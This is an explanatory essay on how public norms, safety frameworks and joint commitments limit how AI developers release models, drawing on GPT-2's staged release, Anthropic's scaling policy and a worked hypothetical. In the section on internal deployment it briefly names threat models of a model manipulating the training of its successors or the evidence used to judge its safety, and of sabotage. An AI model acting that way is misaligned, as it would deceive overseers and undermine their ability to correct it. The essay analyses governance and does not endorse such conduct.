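# How Public Norms and Benchmarks Limit the Ways AI Developers Can Release a Model

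## Release options and how a public norm can bar one

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a model and on what terms. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training on text, images or other data. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. Someone who can use the model only through the developer's website can do only what the website allows, for as long as the developer keeps it running.

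Developers can rarely choose from every release option. Laws, published promises and industry customs may have ruled some out before anyone in the company compares benefits with risks. Outsiders can often tell which options are ruled out, because the promises and customs are public.

### From internal use to open weights

| Release option | Who gains access | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
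| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes, by switching the model off |
| Access for chosen partners | Outside groups that the developer picks, usually under an agreement | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's computers; if partners hold copies, only as far as they keep the agreement |
| Public product or API with safeguards | Anyone who signs up and accepts the terms | Yes for future use, though not for what users have already made with it |
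| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | No |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

Every "yes" in the table depends on the weights staying secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI was attempting a staged release, in which a developer moves between the four options in steps and uses the time between steps to study risks and watch for misuse.

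Waiting is appealing because releasing open weights is permanent. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, points out that researchers can delay publication but cannot undo it. Crootof also warns against making delay a strict rule, because nobody can foresee every misuse and a developer who waited for certainty would keep useful systems from people indefinitely.

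### The basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about what developers should do, known to outsiders and enforced by some penalty for breaking it. For instance, machine-learning researchers expect one another to share their advances so that others can check them, and a laboratory that withholds its work can expect public criticism.

A public commitment is a developer's published statement of what it will or will not do. For example, in May 2019 Hugging Face, then a maker of conversational AI, wrote that it would not release a bigger language model until OpenAI did. Shevlane gives this example in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research.

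A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, the task is to identify which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and the score is the share of correct answers. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported 70.7% for GPT-2, against 63.7% for the previous best model and more than 92% for people.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a promise takes effect, such as the point at which a model can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a toxin. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk of a release, for example a filter that blocks questions about toxins. An if-then commitment links a threshold to the safeguards it requires. A developer might promise, "If our model can guide a novice through making a toxin, we will not offer it to the public until a filter blocks such requests."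 The safety frameworks that leading developers now publish are based largely on such promises.

If the model crosses the threshold in that imaginary promise, the developer can still use two of the options in the table, internal use and access for chosen partners. A public product must wait until the filter works. The developer can never release this model's weights openly, because the filter runs on the developer's computers and anyone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without it.

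### How an option disappears

In the simplest case, a law or a binding promise forbids the option. If a statute required an outside audit before public release, a company without an audit could not release its model publicly, however large the benefit. Contracts work the same way. The outside researchers who studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 in 2019 worked under a licence that, as Shevlane reports, prevented them from passing the model on, so they could not publish the weights even if they thought publication harmless.

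Other options are lawful but impossible to justify to people whose support the developer needs. Staff can resign, customers can leave, and officials or research partners can stop cooperating. A manager who wants to break a known norm has to give these people a reason they would accept. "We think this model is fine" is a weak reason when the norm exists because developers tend to think their models are fine. If the manager has no acceptable reason, the developer drops the proposal early, often without anyone writing it down.

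A norm can also bar a release option by making it too expensive. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would be worth $20 million to a company in goodwill and recruitment, but that breaking a norm to do it carries a 30% chance of losing a $200 million contract. The expected loss is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, three times the gain. This differs from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, though the line is blurred, because the $60 million is a penalty for breaking the norm. The penalty is the same whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so the company can rule out the option without studying the model.

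All of this depends on the norm being public. If a company resolves in an internal memo never to publish models above a certain ability, and then publishes one, nobody outside can tell that it broke its own rule. If the rule is on the company's website, a journalist can compare it with the release, and the managers know this in advance. They also know that their own staff can make the comparison, and that employees will find it easier to object because each can expect colleagues to have noticed too.

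A developer that holds back a model fears that a competitor will publish first and collect the credit. Waiting is easier when every developer knows the rule, knows that the others know it, and knows that all of them would see a breach. Economists and philosophers call this common knowledge, and private caution does not produce it. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook each quietly decided not to release various models because of the risks. Those decisions may have kept particular models from people who would misuse them, but rivals could not rely on them, and outsiders could not complain if the companies stopped holding models back.

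### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. By repeatedly predicting the next word, the model could continue a two-sentence opening for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a technical paper, some code for generating text, and a small version of the model with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

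A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the move was also partly symbolic. The employee reasoned that AI would keep improving, and that a field with no practice in holding anything back would not be ready when it had to. Staff had also seen a Google blog post that listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system, and they wanted to frame the subject first.

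In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", published a 345-million-parameter version and offered the larger versions to selected partners. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November.

Several groups followed the norm. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced GROVER, a model that both writes and detects fake news, built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They published the smaller versions and withheld the largest. They complied only in part, because they released training code that OpenAI had withheld and shared the largest model with more than 30 research teams that applied for it, as lead author Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator because it was "equivalent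 in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT ..." according to a statement quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

Neither group shared OpenAI's view of the danger. AI21 thought the fake-news risk was overemphasised and said it was following out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Zellers told Shevlane that he was not worried about his model, but that publishing the largest version immediately might "rub people the wrong way". The chip maker NVIDIA trained a far larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, and published the code without the weights. According to the senior OpenAI employee, it wanted to avoid bad press. Although OpenAI had not persuaded AI21 or Zellers, it had made immediate publication awkward to defend, and apparently too risky for NVIDIA's reputation.

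Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2, using free computing time from Google that he valued at about $43,000. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI staff spent an hour explaining the possible misuses to him, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but argued that researchers would one day build something dangerous and would need a habit of caution by then. Leahy decided not to publish the model. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* he wrote that delaying a release for more evaluation should be "the norm rather than the exception", and that researchers should not have to fear ridicule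 for it.

Leahy gave up little by not releasing his copy of GPT-2. His *Addendum* to the essay reports that it was much worse than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 109.47, against GPT-2's 8.63. He suspected that others could still use it as a shortcut to a better model, and he thought that publishing it would undercut his message in any case. The episode is good evidence that an appeal to a future norm can persuade someone whom an appeal to present danger did not, but it is weaker evidence about what he would have done with a model that worked.

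CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* reports that many machine-learning researchers saw the policy as a bid for media attention and a blow to academic openness, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. Some critics suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Zellers argued that researchers cannot build defences against a model they cannot study. Others called the delay futile because any competent group could build its own copy.

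The last objection proved partly right. In August, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replication, and *OpenGPT-2* argued that the ease of the work showed many others could do it too. Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, in September. By the time OpenAI completed its schedule in November with *GPT-2 1.5B release*, others had already matched the model. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Shevlane nonetheless judges the staged release a partial success, because roughly four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model. That judgment seems fair, given that the norm was new and many of the people it depended on disliked it.

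The norm had no threshold. In its May update, OpenAI listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use each size of model, how soon others might replicate it and whether anyone had seen misuse, but named no result that would have stopped or permitted the next release. GPT-2's benchmark scores did not provide a threshold either. On WikiText-103, a test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had improved the record only from 18.3 to 17.48, and one researcher joked on Twitter that this 0.8 must be what made it dangerous. GROVER's makers and AI21 used parameter count instead, which was at least easy to compare. But GROVER wrote better fake news than GPT-2 did, so a limit on size did not track the danger that had prompted the caution.

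The norm also had no enforcer. OpenAI could telephone Leahy, but it had no power over him. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, could host discussions and give advice but could not impose a policy on anyone. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* says that the company consulted the Partnership's experts before releasing CTRL. Salesforce then published the model's weights. In 2019 each laboratory decided for itself who should get early access to a model. In 2021 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to make that decision.

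## Listing the commitments that apply and reading what each one forbids

In 2019, AI21 and GROVER's developers had to work out a publication rule from what OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Leading developers now write their rules down. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write parts of them into law.

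To find out how a particular model can be released, someone has to collect every commitment that covers it and read what each one forbids. Collecting them is mostly clerical work, but reading them is harder because the texts mix firm promises with hopes and forecasts, sometimes in the same paragraph.

Suppose that in early December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has finished a very capable new model. Tests show that it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It cannot replace Anthropic's own researchers. The managers want to know whether they may use the model internally, give it to chosen partners, sell it to the public or publish its weights.

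### Collecting the commitments

The list starts with the developer's own framework, in the version in force on the day of the release decision. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, including five times in 2026. When Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December, the newest version listed was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

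An old copy of a policy can badly mislead a reader. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the first version also included a promise to pause if the company could not prepare the safeguards in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains no promise that broad, so a critic who quotes the 2025 wording is holding the company to something it has openly withdrawn.

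The two joint pledges that matter most here are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026.

Company leaders also make promises in essays and announcements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Neither promise appears in version 3.4, so anyone who listed the commitments from the framework alone would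 miss the pause, which matters more for the imaginary model than anything in the framework.

Customs go at the bottom of the list. These are practices developers expect of one another without having signed anything, such as publishing a report on a new model's tests and letting outsiders examine the model before release.

### What the verbs commit a developer to

What a commitment that says "will not deploy" forbids depends on what "deploy" means. Some people use the word only for offering a model to the public, while others use it for putting a model to work anywhere, including among the developer's own staff.

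Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 contains both "will not deploy" and "will not be publicly deployed". Under either phrase, Amazon must keep a model that has crossed one of its thresholds from the public until it has suitable safeguards. The framework is less clear about internal use. Amazon's engineers may use the model without those safeguards if "will not deploy" refers only to public deployment, but not if it covers every kind of deployment. Access for partners is also uncertain, since giving a model to ten chosen customers is deployment, but arguably not public deployment.

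The ambiguity matters because some of the dangers arise inside the company. Anthropic lists the threat of a model that developers use heavily in their own work and that manipulates how they train its successors or the evidence they use to judge its safety. Anthropic's policy is clearer than Amazon's on this point because it refers separately to "publicly" and "internally" deployed models. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But this duty doesn't stop staff from using the model in the meantime.

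A developer that promises to "strive to" do something is promising only to try. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because the company has failed to meet it. If Anthropic does weaken a goal, an outsider can see the change but can hardly prove that the company didn't try to avoid it. Anthropic openly says the goals are "not hard commitments" and describes them as public targets that it will grade itself against.

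"Expect to" is weaker still, because it is a forecast. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard against the misuse of models for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but adds that it cannot guarantee this while attackers keep adapting. The company would therefore not break a promise if attackers got through.

A recommendation binds nobody, including the company that makes it. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, makes recommendations about what "a frontier developer should" be able to show at each level of danger, but it states in the same document that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A journalist who quoted one of these recommendations as Anthropic's own rule would be mistaken, but could fairly ask why the company was falling short of its own advice.

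A word like "or" can affect what a commitment forbids as much as its verb does. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in its periodic Risk Reports, it promises to keep its practice in line with the description "or" to track and report noteworthy changes. The company can therefore drop the safeguard without breaking this promise if it reports doing so. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, which again commits it only to trying.

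### Anthropic's current framework

Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists its own plan in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

The imaginary model crosses the first threshold, which covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" a set of safeguards called ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and security measures to protect the weights. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers.

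Like the promise about a toxin filter, this promise rules out open weights, even though it does not mention release. The developer can still offer a public product with classifiers. It can also give partners access, and can leave out the classifiers for partners who qualify as trusted users.

At the second threshold, a model could help a well-funded team create new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, by replacing one of the few hundred specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Here the two columns differ. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as before, over a wider range of uses. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding: even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to reliably bypass the safeguards, or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

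The third threshold covers models with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic plans to describe the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It also expects to meet its recommended standard but does not guarantee this. The plan does not forbid any release option.

The fourth threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). In the July revision, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it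 enough to keep overall progress level.

Anthropic's firmest promises depend on how it defines the fourth threshold. These are two promises, in an appendix about competitors, to delay development and deployment. They cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines elsewhere in the document as models that cross the automated-research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
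- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

A third case falls between these and is the most likely. Two companies reach the threshold within weeks of each other, and one has poor safeguards. Neither promise then applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which commits it only to discussing a pause.

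Anthropic has a serious reason for this. If careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. But this means the promises stop applying when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it makes that judgement itself.

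Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who carries out and interprets the policy, approve each Risk Report and the release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of a Risk Report but cannot stop a release. Anthropic must use an outside reviewer only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review.

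### How twelve frameworks scored

Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates how developers handle risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the passages that supported it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

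Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
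| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted them from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the study, so the group graded companies partly against its own idea of a good framework. The study checked whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. The low totals are therefore weak evidence that the companies are careless in practice. The comparison between the median and the best existing practices is more informative, because every element of the 54% framework was already in some company's published policy.

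Stelling and colleagues hold that a framework should commit the developer to pause development or deployment if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. A developer that says it "may consider" a pause can meet that commitment by discussing one and rejecting it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it described the limit with a word like "severe" and gave no measurable threshold.

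Several companies also measured their models' risks against those of competitors. If each developer checks only whether its model is riskier than what rivals already offer, all of them can lower their standards together without any company breaking its promise.

Given these results, anyone listing the commitments will have to mark many entries "unclear" and will often have to leave the column for who decides blank. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% does not apply to version 3.4.

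### The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded exist largely because of that agreement. The companies also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

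That last promise is broader than anything in Anthropic's current framework. It covers development as well as deployment, and it has no exception for what competitors are doing. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models exceed them, so a company that never defines "intolerable" in measurable terms can hardly break the promise. Still, when a developer's framework has no provision for stopping, an outsider can cite the Seoul text and ask whether the company still stands by it.

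The White House Accord has fewer signatories and says less about dangerous models. Six companies signed it, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

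1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

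The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

These terms rule out no release option. The Accord has no capability threshold, deadline or penalty, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. The auditor assesses the controls and the committee makes sure any faults are fixed, but a company could release a model before fixing them. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

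The Accord is still worth listing because it makes some questions harder to avoid. If one of the six companies releases a frontier model and no outside auditor has examined its controls, a reporter can ask why. The company cannot dismiss outside audits as a fringe demand, because its own leader signed a document calling for them.

### Customs and the Partnership on AI's guidance

Customs are harder to list because they have no official text. The best-known is publishing a system card, a report that describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards, when the model is released. Anthropic treats this custom as settled, noting that its Risk Reports, unlike system cards, will not accompany each new release. A developer that follows the custom has to finish and write up its tests before it launches a product. The custom limits internal use less, since there may be no launch for a card to accompany.

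In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI tries to write such customs down. A developer picks one of three classes of model and one of four types of release, and the website returns a set of practices. Some are "baseline", the suggested minimum, and others are "recommended" for developers willing to do more. For example, the baseline for narrow, specialised models with open weights is to publish a "key ingredient list" that includes details such as computing power and training data, report the tests the developer ran, and build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. A licence that prohibits harmful uses is recommended but is not part of the baseline.

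Under the guidance's sorting questions, a model belongs in the top class, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", if it fits any one of several descriptions, including that the provider lets it carry out commands or take actions in the real world. The guidance gives GPT-4 and early versions of Claude as examples of the class below. Coding agents and other models that act on a user's behalf are now ordinary products, so on a literal reading many of them belong in the top class, including some that are far from the most capable.

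The guidance specifies little about which models a developer must hold back. Even for the specialised models in the lowest class, under the baseline, developers set up their own processes for deciding on staged releases and "when a model should not be released". The Partnership on AI therefore asks for a rule but leaves its content to the company. The guidance also divides the release options in its own way. Its "closed development" category covers both internal use and limited outside testing, which most developers plan for separately. Anyone using the guidance alongside a framework has to match the categories by what people can do with the model, because the labels differ.

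### The list for the imaginary model

| Commitment | Trigger | Option barred | Exceptions and limits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Open weights; a public product without classifiers | Trusted users can skip the classifiers; details may change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
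| Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads | Model crosses the automated-research threshold and no rival is close | Any deployment, and further development, as needed | Lapses when the lead does | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | Model crosses the same threshold and every rival at that level has strong safeguards | Any deployment, and further development, as needed | Depends on what Anthropic can learn about rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
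| Anthropic's pause of 30 November | Model is new and "advanced" | General release | Internal use and partner access are not general release | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments | Safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | Development and all deployment | Company sets the threshold | Each company |
| White House Accord | Company trains or deploys frontier models | None | No penalty or deadline | Each company, with its board committee overseeing |
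| System card custom | Developer releases a model publicly | Public release without a report | Unclear for internal use | Nobody in particular |

The imaginary model cannot replace Anthropic's researchers, so neither promise to delay applies to it. The weapons safeguards rule out open weights. A public product with classifiers would satisfy the framework, and it would satisfy the Seoul commitments if Anthropic judged that the classifiers reduced the risk enough. But the pause rules out general release for now, which leaves internal use and access for chosen partners. If Anthropic lifted the pause, the managers could start preparing a public product and its system card, but they still could not release the weights.

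## Judging whether a norm has the standing to bind

Anthropic alone wrote four of the seven entries in that list, and the custom of publishing system cards has no particular author. A manager who finds an entry inconvenient will ask why the company should obey it, and its presence on the list is not a good reason.

Few release norms carry a penalty that would be enough to make them binding. They work mainly through legitimacy: the people they cover accept them as right or fitting and follow them without being forced. Bernstein (2011) points out in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that legitimacy matters most where the other ways of securing obedience, force and rewards, are unavailable or too expensive.

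### Three kinds of acceptance

People accept some norms because they expect to benefit. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of research on how organisations win approval, calls this pragmatic legitimacy. NVIDIA, for example, apparently withheld its model's weights in 2019 to avoid bad press. Such acceptance lasts only as long as the expected benefit. If journalists had lost interest in the subject, NVIDIA would have had little reason left to withhold the weights.

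A norm has moral legitimacy when people believe it is right. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private partly because he had come to believe in caution as a general rule. A belief like that can last even when incentives change. Moral conviction can also lead people to oppose a norm, as when Rowan Zellers argued that secrecy hampers defence.

Suchman's remaining kind is cognitive legitimacy, in which people take a norm so much for granted that they hardly think of breaking it. In 2019, openness was the AI norm closest to this condition. OpenAI's staged release broke a habit that many researchers had never had to defend, which helps explain why a nine-month delay caused so much anger. Norms of restraint are less taken for granted.

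A norm may need to win support from different groups for different reasons. Bernstein observes that campaign groups often value accountability, openness and a chance to take part, while businesses may care more about efficiency and fair competition. A threshold that costs every developer the same might satisfy developers but still look illegitimate to a public-health group that never saw a draft.

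Acceptance of a norm is hard to detect when following it also serves self-interest. It is easier to see when someone obeys a rule they disagree with. Bernstein argues that an institution has no authority in any meaningful sense if its members decide each time whether to support it. AI21 showed acceptance in 2019 when it limited its release out of respect for colleagues whose fears it did not share, though it did so only once and gave up little.

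### What the Forest Stewardship Council had to build

Private rule-makers have to earn the legitimacy that governments can claim from elections or treaties. *Can Non-State Global Governance Be Legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) describes how they do so, drawing on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry. Its main example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental and social groups founded in 1993 after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty.

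The Council makes decisions through three chambers, representing environmental, social and economic interests. Each has equal weight, so timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. Governments have no formal role. Outside auditors check any company that wants the Council's label, and buyers create the pressure to get it, for example when a shop refuses uncertified wood.

Bernstein and Cashore describe three phases in the life of such a scheme. The companies that join early already come close to meeting its rules, so joining is easy for them and changes little. Growth in the second phase is harder, because companies with worse practices will join only if the rules stay easy, while campaigners, having watched the early members comply, want tougher ones. Some companies set up rival schemes instead. In the final phase, people still argue about what the rules should be, but no longer about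 whether the scheme has the right to make them. No scheme had reached that phase by 2007, so it is a prediction.

Safety frameworks have few of these mechanisms. Each developer writes its own rules, and outsiders don't vote on them. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that enforcement under this kind of self-regulation depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there are no standardised external audits of the frameworks. A hospital that wanted to buy only from audited developers would therefore have no common label to look for. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, which made the commitments easy to sign but postponed the dispute over how strict the thresholds should be.

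Forestry offers some grounds for optimism. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, at first kept as much control as it could over its certification scheme, adding only an outside advisory committee. The market did not accept this, and the association handed the rules to an independent board representing several interests. Self-written rules can therefore gain standing over time. But the association was competing with the Council for buyers' approval, and AI developers do not yet face a comparable competitor.

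### How safety frameworks spread

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread among countries. Advocates first persuade a few governments. Once enough governments agree, usually at least a third of them, the norm reaches a tipping point, and others adopt it because they want to belong and be well regarded. Eventually people follow it from habit and stop discussing it. Women's suffrage spread this way. The first 20 countries took 82 years to adopt it, counting from an early campaigners' conference in 1848, and about 48 more followed in the next 20 years.

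Safety frameworks have spread faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces their spread. Its first edition, in August 2024, compared three companies' policies. Four more companies later joined the 16 that had signed in Seoul, and by December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. On a simple count, the norm passed its tipping point of a third, or about seven companies, within about two years.

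That count makes the norm look stronger than it is. Only nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release. So although 60% of the signatories had published a framework, only 45% had committed in advance to conditions for holding a model back.

It also matters which companies are missing. Finnemore and Sikkink call some adopters critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For example, a ban on landmines needs the countries that make them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories without a published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If one of them released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the other companies' frameworks would do nothing to contain it.

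New laws make it harder to tell whether companies follow the norm out of habit. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a company that publishes one now may just be obeying the law.

Finnemore and Sikkink also look at whether those who break a norm give reasons for doing so. The United States justified its continued use of landmines in South Korea, which it probably would not have done unless it recognised a norm against them. The same test works for system cards. A developer that launches a model without one and apologises for the delay is treating the card as something it owes. If the developer offers no excuse and nobody asks for one, the custom is probably no longer binding.

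### When companies treat their own tests as standards

A norm can also look more settled than it is because of what people call it. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments give AI evaluations unearned authority by talking about them as if they were technical standards.

A technical standard here means an agreed way of carrying out a process. Experts develop it and a recognised body usually approves it. Most standards are voluntary, so their writers have to win acceptance through a fair procedure. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, requires a balance of interests and has strict voting rules and a policy for handling objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, requires only "rough consensus", but that still means persuading most of the people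 involved.

In other industries, people first agree on what a product must do and then test whether it does. For example, they decide how well a car must protect its passengers before they crash-test it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI developers have reversed this order. A company designs a test, reports the score and presents it as evidence of safety, although nobody else has agreed that the test measures the right thing. New tests appear constantly, so the company can pick the ones that suit it.

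Treating safety as a technical matter also hides political choices. OpenAI has described itself as "leading the way in safety", citing its work on child safety, bias and elections. Work on bias requires someone to decide what counts as a biased answer, and skill in training models does not qualify a person to decide that for everyone.

The essay relies heavily on quotations from company websites, testimony and government plans. These show how people talk, but not that any official mistook a company's test for an agreed standard, and some of them do not use the word "standard". Still, companies do use the word loosely. In version 2.2 of its policy, in a passage that METR reproduces, Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards "tell us what standard should apply" at each threshold, although it had written that standard itself. Governments also blur the difference between standards and evaluations.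 In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think that turning every evaluation into a formal standard would solve the problem, because companies have captured standards bodies as well. They want agreement on the goals to come before the tests, and they want experts in the relevant harms and people affected by AI systems to help decide what the tests measure.

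### Whether anyone else could have written the tests

Developers can reasonably reply that they know their models best, that they can test them before anyone else, and that no outside body had suitable tests ready when they started. Abdu and Jacobs accept that many of the technical experts work in industry. They also quote Amodei, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and much less developed than the science of testing aeroplanes and cars.

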